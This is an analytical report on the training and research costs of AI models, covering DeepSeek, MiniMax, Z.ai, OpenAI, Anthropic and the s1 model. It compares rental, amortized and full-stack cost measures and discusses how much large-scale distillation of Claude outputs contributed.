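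Neither side in the argument gave the price of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. At an illustrative installed cost of $40,000 per chip, its 2,048 chips would cost about $82 million. That is about fifteen times the rental cost of the run and a twentieth of the estimated price of the fleet.

Several other measures can be calculated using the earlier assumptions for the invented cluster: a four-year life, 1.4 kilowatts per chip and electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour.

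| What is being priced | Measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Turning V3-Base into R1 | Rental | $294,000 |
| V3's run on idle chips | Marginal, electricity only | $0.3 million |
| V3's run on DeepSeek's own chips | Amortized, with electricity | $3.5 million |
| V3's run | Rental | $5.6 million |
| V3's run and the experiments behind it | Full-stack, computing only | $7 million to $56 million |
| The 2,048 chips | Acquisition | $82 million |
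| The whole shared fleet | Acquisition | $1.6 billion |
| The fleet and its operation | Acquisition plus operating cost | $2.5 billion |

The range for experiments is the roughest entry. It runs from 1.2 times the final run, Cottier and colleagues' lowest multiple, to ten times, Denain and Wu's highest, and DeepSeek may not resemble the developers behind either figure. For example, the $5.6 million leaves out the several months that, according to Patel and colleagues, a team spent developing multi-head latent attention. This technique greatly reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. DeepSeek had introduced it in an earlier model, so the work belongs partly to V3 and partly to that model, and there is no correct way to divide it.

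### R1's part in training V3

The costs of V3 and R1 can't simply be added up as parent and then child, because DeepSeek used what it calls an internal DeepSeek-R1 model to produce reasoning data for V3's post-training. It distilled R1 into V3 through specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, which it first trained partly on R1's answers. The specialists then generated answers to many problems, and DeepSeek trained V3 on the good ones.

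The released R1 can't have been the teacher at every step, because DeepSeek used V3 to help make R1, for instance to judge answers. The internal model was presumably an earlier version of R1.

When DeepSeek added the same kind of data from the teacher to the training of an older model, V2.5, the model's score on competition-style mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its score on a coding test rose from 31.1% to 37.4%.

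V3's published costs almost certainly leave out the training of the internal model that served as its teacher. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training are less than two and a half hours on the full cluster, and the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero alone took twenty times as many chip-hours. If the teacher cost about as much as the released R1, including it would raise V3's total by only 5%. Adding R1's $294,000 to V3's $5.6 million would account for the teacher if it came out of the training runs that DeepSeek later listed for R1, but it's unclear whether it did.

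The sums are small for DeepSeek because it could build the reasoning model that V3 learned from. A follower with $5.6 million and a copy of the V3 report would still have to train such a model or collect answers from someone else's. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had also collected some of its data from OpenAI's models. Amodei took no position on such reports. If they are true, OpenAI paid for some of the work behind V3, and even a complete account of DeepSeek's own spending would leave that out.

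### Had frontier AI become cheap?

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models. CTV News reports that investors around the world sold technology shares in January 2025, and that Nvidia's fell by about 17%. When the $294,000 figure for R1 appeared in September, ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* described an industry-leading model created "on a pittance". CTV News reported the figure alongside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost his company "much more" than $100 million.

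These comparisons use the rental cost of a final run, or of its last stage, and don't always use the same measure on both sides. Altman was talking about the kind of training that produced V3, so $5.6 million is the right figure to compare with his. The one-fiftieth figure implies that comparable models cost about $280 million. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million chip-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. That is eleven times V3's total and comes to $62 million at $2 an hour, so V3's saving over Llama is impressive but much smaller than fiftyfold.

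An established AI company with a few thousand suitable chips and a team that understood DeepSeek's methods could have trained a model like V3 for between $0.3 million and $5.6 million, depending on what else it could have done with the chips.

An entrant would have needed far more. Renting 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour costs $36 million, and buying them costs $82 million. A year on that cluster provides 6.4 times as many chip-hours as V3's final run, which leaves reasonable room for experiments. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150. At $330,000 each a year, the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed for GPT-4's developers, salaries would add $50 million, although pay in Hangzhou may be lower. The first year would then cost roughly $90 million with rented chips or $130 million with purchased ones. Many companies and any mid-sized state could afford that, but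 a university department could not.

Access to advanced chips was also an obstacle. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the ban on shipping them to China, and that money had never been the problem.

A company that copies DeepSeek's methods comes closest to paying the published price. DeepSeek described those methods in detail, so the company could skip much of the exploration, though it would still need engineers who could make the methods work. Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy the improvements almost immediately. Anyone who only wanted a model as good as V3 could download V3 itself, because DeepSeek released the weights.

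### Was the low figure misleading?

Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure "wrong" as the cost of V3, and compared it to presenting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called DeepSeek's claim "misleading" because it left out research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data.

The criticism is fair as a response to the headlines but rather unfair to DeepSeek, which had listed nearly the same omissions in its own paper. Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had deliberately left the amount of computing out of the first R1 paper because it would have revealed that the company had more chips than people believed. DeepSeek later reported a run on 512 chips that lasted less than twelve days, which would not have revealed a larger supply of chips.

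Their case relies on acquisition and full-stack costs, which are the right measures for an entrant that wants to invent new methods and keep producing models for years, as DeepSeek did. Even for that entrant, $1.6 billion is too high a price for V3, because it includes High-Flyer's trading and chips that V3 never used. The figure is little help in predicting what an incumbent will do next, because most of it is a sunk cost. Applying it to a follower would be a serious mistake. A government that believed nobody could match V3 for less than a billion dollars would look for the next developer only among very large companies and overlook a firm with 2,048 chips.

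### The expected trend

Amodei argued that the industry should have expected V3's low cost. Companies keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling by a factor of about four a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train roughly a year earlier, so an equally good model should have cost three to four times less by January 2025. He judged V3 to be enough worse than Sonnet to account for another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would be on trend.

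If "a few" means $30 million to $50 million, an eighth of that is $4 million to $6 million, close to DeepSeek's figure. The match depends on generous rounding. Amodei said the American models that V3 resembled were seven to ten months older, and at a fourfold annual decline, costs would fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Using 2.2, the expected cost would be $7 million to $11 million, making V3 somewhat cheaper than the trend predicts. The gap would be larger at the 1.68-fold annual decline that Amodei and his colleagues published in 2020, although he thought progress had sped up since.

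Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter limits on chip sales to China, which would have been harder to defend if DeepSeek had made chips less important. But SemiAnalysis also used a rate of fourfold a year. Epoch AI, which had no such stake, also attributed V3's advantage over older models to ordinary progress in methods, and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. Amodei's comparison is also consistent, since it uses the costs of final runs on both sides.

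The trend helps followers most. If it holds, a run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in a year and $2.5 million in two, for the same ability. Someone worried about dangerous models could therefore accept everything Amodei wrote about V3 and still find the trend alarming. It helps much less if an entrant wants to compete at the frontier, because leading companies also get more ability for the same budget and, as Amodei observed, spend their savings on training better models.

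He also wrote that producing R1 from V3 had probably been "very cheap", and DeepSeek's own figure, released eight months later, supported this. He didn't expect the cost to stay low. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and companies were already preparing to spend hundreds of millions.

### V4 and DeepSeek's accounts in 2026

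DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no section on training costs, but it includes enough detail to estimate them. The larger model, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of six operations per active parameter per token, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. If DeepSeek got as much computation from each chip-hour as it did with V3, the run took 7.9 million chip-hours and would cost $16 million at $2 an hour. The same method gives about $4 million for the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best models on reasoning tests.

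These estimates cover less of the work than the V3 figure did, because post-training has grown. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. The cost of that last step alone would be a very poor measure of what it took to make V4. V4.1-Flash, released in September, outperforms V4-Pro while using at most 16 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek (2026) attributes the model's results to new pre-training methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

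Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million yuan from January to July. These figures imply costs of about 1.2 billion yuan, or $170 million at seven yuan to the dollar. This is the closest available figure to a full-stack cost for the company. The estimated cost of V4-Pro's pre-training is about a tenth of it. The total may still be too low, because High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research and computing in its first three years and may have some of the hardware on its books.

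According to Huxiu, DeepSeek then raised about 150 billion yuan, or $21 billion, in two rounds within half a year. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, noted that by early September DeepSeek had not publicly responded to reports of the second round. One motive was to keep its researchers, whom larger companies were hiring away, since an outside valuation gave their share options a price. The other was to pay for computing. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia that will draw about a gigawatt and hold at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. It has the money for the chips, but Huawei could at first supply only about 16,000.

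## OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai: spending outside the final training run

DeepSeek is a private company, so outsiders mostly have to guess what it spends on research. Two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax makes language and video models and a popular AI companion app, while Z.ai mainly sells access to its language models. To list, both had to publish prospectuses, which include what they spent on computing for research.

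Denain and Wu compared those sums with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs, and added an older estimate for OpenAI. Their results are the best available evidence on how much developers spend on computing before the final run.

### Where the figures come from

OpenAI has not published accounts, so Epoch AI estimated its 2024 spending from press reports about documents the company had shown investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, but the $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If it meant three years, the total would be $6 billion.

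Companies pay to train a model before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released in a window shifted one quarter later. For example, they matched Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025.

The choice of time period matters when spending grows quickly. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Z.ai spent 1.15 billion yuan, or about $160 million, on computing services for research in the first half of 2025. That is about three-quarters of what Denain and Wu count for the whole year. If some of this money went toward models released after September, Denain and Wu have underestimated the share of spending that went to final training runs.

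To price the final runs, Denain and Wu converted Epoch AI's estimates of training compute to dollars, using the formula and the ranges for utilization and chip-hour prices given earlier. They handled the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges. Each round used the same utilization and chip-hour price for every model, because they think both depend mostly on the market and the period. A wrong guess about either one therefore affects all the models in the same direction instead of averaging out.

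| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research computing | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final training runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Everything else | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

It is fairly safe to conclude that all three companies spent most of the money on something other than the final runs. If the published shares for MiniMax and Z.ai correspond to the middle of the ranges for utilization and price, using the lowest utilization and the highest price would roughly double them, to 49% for MiniMax and 27% for Z.ai. For OpenAI, even the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, $1.2 billion, is less than a quarter of $5 billion.

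The estimates are weaker for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu give its utilization as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The figures for DeepSeek's R1-Zero implied about 1%, so the lower range looks more realistic and may still be too high. Lower utilization would make the final runs more expensive and raise their share of the total.

The shares also measure money, not computing operations. Chips used for experiments sit idle more than chips used for final training, either between runs or after a job fails. If a dollar of experiments buys half as many operations as a dollar of final training, final runs would account for 18% of the operations at OpenAI, 22% at Z.ai and 37% at MiniMax. A rule that counts only the final run would then miss a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

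### What a leader pays and what a follower pays

OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $480 million went to final training runs. A company trying to do something new has to budget for the whole $5 billion, because it can't tell in advance which experiments will fail. But a company that already knew everything OpenAI had learned could have repeated the final runs for about a tenth of that.

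So the full-stack cost is a good guide to who could be first to build a dangerous model, but it may badly overstate what a follower would have to spend. The size of the overstatement depends on how many experiments the follower can skip.

Denain and Wu looked for an answer in the final training run's share of each company's spending, which should be higher for followers that skip experiments. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, as does Anthropic's report that MiniMax had distilled Claude models on a large scale. Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't fit, because it is close to OpenAI's 9.6% even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as Z.ai and was further ahead.

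MiniMax's result is also less certain than it looks. Much of its final-run spending went to one video generator, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. They treat this share as a lower bound because they removed Hailuo from the final runs but left its experiments in the research total. Hailuo earned about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the research computing, the share for the remaining models would be 18%.

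The totals for research computing also disagree. Epoch AI, in a separate breakdown of company spending, gives MiniMax $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for a twelve-month period that includes those nine months. Both figures could be right only if MiniMax spent nothing on research computing in the last quarter of 2024, when its whole research budget was about $50 million. If computing took its usual share of that budget, the twelve-month total would be about $180 million.

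| Assumption | Final runs' share at MiniMax |
|---|---|
| As published | 22.6% |
| Hailuo removed from final runs only | 12.2% |
| Hailuo removed from final runs, and a third of research computing removed with it | 18% |
| Research computing of $180 million | 18% |
| Both of the last two changes | 14% |

A share of 14% would put MiniMax close to Z.ai, and the evidence for catching up would mostly vanish.

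Z.ai's figure also understates total spending and overstates the share for final runs, because it includes fees paid to outside computing providers but not the hardware Z.ai owned. The error is probably small. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a close reading of both prospectuses, notes that Z.ai's largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 included computing hardware, but that by 2025 its five biggest suppliers were all cloud companies.

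With error bars this wide, three companies can't settle the question.

### A better test of catching up

The share of spending that goes outside the final training run may not show whether followers save money by copying leaders' experiments. A follower can spend those savings on its own experiments, which would make its share look like a leader's. The argument about followers is about how much they must spend in total to reach a given ability.

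The evidence here is more favourable to followers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on an index of cyber capabilities, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Cyberattacks are among the harms that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

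If Z.ai were seven months behind OpenAI and had to repeat all of its work, the delay would save Z.ai only about half the cost, because OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. A full year's delay would save two-thirds. The actual difference is much larger. At the rate of its first six months, Z.ai would spend $320 million to $370 million on research computing in 2025. OpenAI's projected figure for that year, according to Epoch AI, was about $9 billion, roughly 25 times as much.

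This comparison somewhat understates the cost of following. OpenAI's research also covers products that Z.ai never tried to match, and the gap in cyber abilities is from 2026, when Z.ai was probably spending more than the year before. A single index may also overstate the abilities of a follower that has worked hard on what the index measures. But these corrections would have to be very large to bring a factor of 25 down to two or three. Z.ai probably skipped a lot of exploration that OpenAI paid for, even though Z.ai's ratio of final runs to research doesn't show it.

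The $27 million for Z.ai's final runs pays for about 10^25 FLOP at the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges. That is half the compute used to train GPT-4, and it was spread over a year's worth of models.

### MiniMax never bought a cluster

The $800 million price of GPT-4's hardware would have been irrelevant to MiniMax because, ChinaTalk found, the company owns no training clusters. MiniMax calls this a "light-asset" strategy. It rents from a changing list of cloud companies, most of them Chinese and some based in Singapore.

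At $2 per chip-hour, $141 million rents about 8,000 chips for a year. Buying that many at the illustrative price of $40,000 each would have cost MiniMax $320 million before it had trained anything. Renting also let the company grow in steps. Its research spending, including staff, was $11 million in 2022, $70 million in 2023 and $189 million in 2024. Taibo reports that it reached $253 million in 2025 and attributes the latest increase to cloud fees for training. The four-year total was about $520 million, and MiniMax spent less on research in each of those years than the cluster would have cost.

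The $520 million figure is useful to an entrant because it includes failures and salaries. It is far more than the $32 million that MiniMax's final runs cost in the year studied, but a company that can persuade investors to cover years of losses, as MiniMax did, could comfortably afford it.

A tax or export restriction on chips would affect a company like this only through the firms it rents computing from, which would raise their prices or run out of chips. Shortages do affect companies that rent. Caixin Global (2026) reported in June that MiniMax and Z.ai had raised the prices of their services, partly because computing capacity was limited.

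### Staff

In Epoch AI's breakdown, staff accounted for 15% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 ($48 million of $314 million) and 23% of Z.ai's in the first half of the year ($72 million of $312 million). Research computing took 45% at MiniMax. At Z.ai it took 51% by Caixin Global's figure or 59% by Epoch AI's. Staff and other costs together made up 30% of Anthropic's 2025 spending, but Epoch AI could not separate the two.

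These shares are lower than the 29% to 49% that Cottier and colleagues found for research staff, but they are shares of a company's total spending, including the cost of serving customers. Staff made up about a quarter of combined spending on staff and research computing at MiniMax, and slightly more at Z.ai. The share for research staff alone is lower, because the payrolls also include salespeople and managers.

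Lower wages help to explain the difference from the American models. Z.ai's workforce shrank from about 1,000 to 800 by mid-2025, so the $72 million it spent on staff in half a year is roughly $160,000 a year per person. That is about half the median pay assumed for GPT-4's developers. Salaries are a smaller obstacle than computing for a Chinese company following the leading developers.

### What the leaders spend now

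Anthropic published its own listing document in October 2026, and the sums in it are far larger than any in the March study. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense rose to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, from $2.3 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, it was nearly $10 billion. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, traces this growth from $433 million in 2023.

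Much of this money pays for answering customers' requests. Epoch AI estimates that research took about 60% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025. If that share still held in the third quarter of 2026, research computing would have cost about $6 billion that quarter. At the shares Denain and Wu found, final runs would have cost $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion. The true costs are probably lower, because sales have grown so fast that customers must be using a larger share of the chips.

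OpenAI is spending on a similar scale. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple the year before. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, which fits with OpenAI's audited accounts obtained by the press. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, the accounts show costs of $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

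Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of its near-term bill is fixed. Anthropic owes the fixed part whether or not it does another training run, so it shouldn't affect that decision. But the company ran short in the third quarter and bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts. It says such computing "currently costs significantly more", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. An extra run at that point would have meant buying more chip-hours at the higher short-term price or taking them from work that needed them. The marginal cost of a run was therefore above the average in Anthropic's accounts, whereas for an owner with idle chips it would be below the average.

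### How far to trust company accounts

Financial accounts are better evidence than the figure a developer chooses to publish for a single training run, because auditors check the annual accounts and companies can be punished for false statements. The accounts can still mislead anyone who wants to know what a model costs.

Net losses are the worst guide to how much a company spends. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Strauss and O'Reilly point out that $94.3 billion of this came from convertible notes and similar contracts. As the company's valuation rose, the shares it owed to investors became worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash changes hands. The operating loss was $1.3 billion. MiniMax's net loss for 2025 is misleading in the same way. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) puts it at 12.76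 billion yuan, or about $1.8 billion, while Taibo puts the adjusted loss at $250 million.

Commitments to future spending are also easy to misread. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes contracts that run for one to 20 years, and a week later Nolan put Anthropic's total commitments at $895 billion. These sums are a good guide to how much computing the company expects to need, but almost no help in estimating the cost of any one model.

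The accounts can also switch from one measure of cost to another. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available, which is close to rental cost. Now it increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and spreads the cost over time as if it had bought the machines. Its reported computing expense will become more like amortized cost, so the difference between its 2025 and 2027 figures will partly reflect the change in accounting method.

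Denain and Wu had hoped that stock market listings by Anthropic, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and OpenAI would let them extend their analysis. SpaceX went public in June, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. Anthropic has made a filing, but Strauss and O'Reilly complain that it leaves out how much of the company's contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. Anthropic also doesn't publish its models' training compute. Denain and Wu could estimate this figure for MiniMax and Z.ai because those companies publish most of their models.

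The filings do show that leaders can raise much more money than followers. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, Anthropic offers 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Z.ai plans to raise $2.2 billion in a second listing, in Shanghai, mostly to develop models. This is about a twenty-fifth as much, but it would pay for Z.ai's research computing at the early 2025 rate for about six years.

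## s1 and open-weight models: starting from another developer's work

MiniMax and Z.ai followed the leaders, but they still paid to pre-train their own models. A team of ten researchers, most of them at Stanford University and the University of Washington, skipped that step. In January 2025 they took an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it further on 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's models. The resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. That costs $14 at $2 per chip-hour, or $19 at the $2.74 that EconoTimes reported for October 2026.

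### What the researchers did

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They dropped badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Alibaba models could already solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains of reasoning, and used them to fine-tune (train further) Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

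"s1: Simple test-time scaling" also describes a way to improve the finished model's answers without more training. When s1 is about to stop reasoning, the software can block the ending and add the word "Wait", and the model then often finds and corrects a mistake.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting point | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
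| s1 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher | 60.0% | not tested | not tested |

AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions at PhD level. The AIME result is striking, but that test has only 30 problems. The base model solved 8, s1 solved 17 and the teacher solved 18. On the science questions, s1 was still 14 points behind o1-preview. On the 2025 edition of AIME, s1 scored 36.7% at best, a drop of 20 points. DeepSeek's R1 also scored lower on that edition, by 10 points.

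The choice of examples made a big difference. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the same pool gave only 36.7% on AIME 2024. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, about the same as the chosen 1,000, but took 394 chip-hours. The team could get its result in 7 chip-hours because it had already collected far more answers than it used.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had learned to reason during pre-training on trillions of tokens, and that their 1,000 examples only activated the ability. If they are right, Alibaba paid for most of what s1 can do.

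### Adding up the layers

A week after releasing s1, the team made a better version, s1.1, by having DeepSeek's R1 answer the same 1,000 questions. DeepSeek has published the cost of R1, but Google has not published the cost of the Gemini model that served as the teacher for s1. This makes it easier to estimate the total cost of s1.1, including its teacher model.

The paper gives token counts but no dollar figures, so the table uses an assumed price of $10 per million tokens for a teacher model's output. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 series, which includes the base model, on up to 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training the base model's 32.5 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The price of that training is based on an assumed 30% utilization and $2 per chip-hour.

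| Layer | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning run | 7 chip-hours | $14 |
| The 1,000 answers used for training | 4.7 million tokens | $47 |
| The full pool of answers, from Gemini | 212 million tokens | $2,100 |
| Comparison run on the full pool | 394 chip-hours | $790 |
| Final run of the base model | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | $6.6 million |
| Final runs of the teacher, R1, including V3 | 2.9 million chip-hours | $5.9 million |
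| Both models with the research behind them | 1.2 to 10 times the final runs | $15 million to $125 million |

The team's own share is about $3,000, roughly 200 times the price of the final run. That excludes testing, salaries, and the use of Anthropic's Claude to grade and sort questions. A few weeks of ten researchers' time would cost far more than all the computing.

### Who should carry the upstream cost?

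An accountant could count none, a share, or all of the $12.5 million that Alibaba and DeepSeek spent on final training runs as part of the cost of s1.1.

Counting none of the development costs of Qwen and R1 gives the marginal cost, which is the right measure for predicting who could make a similar model next. Other developers have already paid those costs, and anyone can download the models. A university department can therefore afford to make s1.1 many times over, even if it could never have afforded to make V3.

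Assigning the full $12.5 million to s1.1 shows what it would have cost if Alibaba and DeepSeek had not released their models. It also shows who could have got there first, since the first developer has no existing model to build on. But the figure can't be added up across models, because the same spending would be counted more than once. If a thousand projects each reported the full $12.5 million, they would appear to have spent $12.5 billion in total, when the real sum was still $12.5 million.

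Sharing the cost avoids this, but there is no natural way to divide it. An equal split among a thousand projects would assign $12,500 to each. A split by tokens would assign s1.1 almost none of R1's cost, because 1,000 answers are a tiny part of everything R1 has generated. If the follower buys the outputs, the price may already cover part of the teacher's development cost, and adding another share would count that part twice.

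The accounting rules that Casper and colleagues propose count the cost of training a teacher model but exempt openly released models. Qwen and R1 are both open, so the total for s1.1 would include no upstream cost. Oddly, the total for the original s1, the weaker of the two models, might have to include the cost of training Gemini. Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide whether a distilled model's cost should include its teacher's.

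### Claude as an unwilling teacher

The s1 team needed only a few million tokens for its final run, but companies have collected far more. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and training their own models on the results. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

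Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and shared infrastructure, and in some cases through other companies that had seen the same activity. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic caught it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Those 13 million exchanges would then hold 130 billion to 325 billion tokens. At the $10 per million tokens assumed for s1, MiniMax would have paid $1.3 million to $3.3 million, or 1% to 2% of the $141 million that Denain and Wu count as its research computing for a year. Even at three times that price, the total would be under $10 million.

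Training on the answers is cheap too. One pass over 325 billion tokens with a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token takes about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That requires 73,000 chip-hours and costs $146,000, and 500 chips could do it in six days.

This weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, because extraction at scale requires advanced chips. The follower does need chips to pre-train its model and to do reinforcement learning afterwards, but it needs few for the copying itself. Lambert argues nearly the opposite, that buying a model's outputs is a way to get more computing without owning chips. A company pays as it goes, and getting into a forbidden service is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs.

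The reported numbers have since grown. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a further accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). On the same assumptions about length and price, that operation would have cost $15 million to $38 million. The companies may not have paid all of it, because the attackers reportedly used stolen credit cards and access keys.

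The price of a teacher's outputs also depends on how hard its owner makes them to get. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that developers can slow down suspicious accounts and disrupt the networks that resell access, which makes distillation more expensive without raising the price of ordinary use. So far the resellers have adapted. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account Anthropic banned.

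*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), an economic analysis, considers what a developer can do if it cannot reliably detect the copying. One option is to distil its own model and sell the cheap version before anyone else does. That may protect the developer's income, depending on how cheaply it can bring the new model to market, but it does not keep the abilities from spreading.

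### How much does distillation transfer?

American agencies think distillation transfers a great deal. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say that it greatly reduces their time and spending. Just Security also concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic has measured how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. The number of exchanges shows that companies wanted the data, but not how much the data improved their models.

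People who train models for a living tend to be more sceptical. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes another model's answers as a cheap way to get reasoning started, with the big gains coming later from reinforcement learning. In that stage a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's are a poor substitute. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a company can skip the other model's answers, though R1-Zero was less polished. Zyphra distils other companies' models itself, so the essay is hardly neutral, but R1-Zero is good evidence for its main point.

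Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible but takes MiniMax's and Moonshot's more seriously. Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data, and the two companies may have collected ten times as much. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, he argues that distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. The s1 team found that answers from Claude 3.7 produced a worse student than answers from R1.

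In one experiment, learning from commercial models' reasoning helped a small model much more on easy mathematics than on hard mathematics. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on reasoning from three commercial models. Its score on grade-school word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with only 3% when it was trained on questions and answers without the reasoning. On competition mathematics, it scored between 12% and 16% with the reasoning and 11% without. The untuned model scored so low that it was probably failing to present its answers properly, so some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format.

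*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) describes a different weakness. A student model with 8 billion parameters reached 99% of its 32-billion-parameter teacher's score in the subjects it had trained on, but it scored about three points lower on other tests than it had before distillation. A developer that tested only the trained subjects would think it had copied the teacher almost perfectly.

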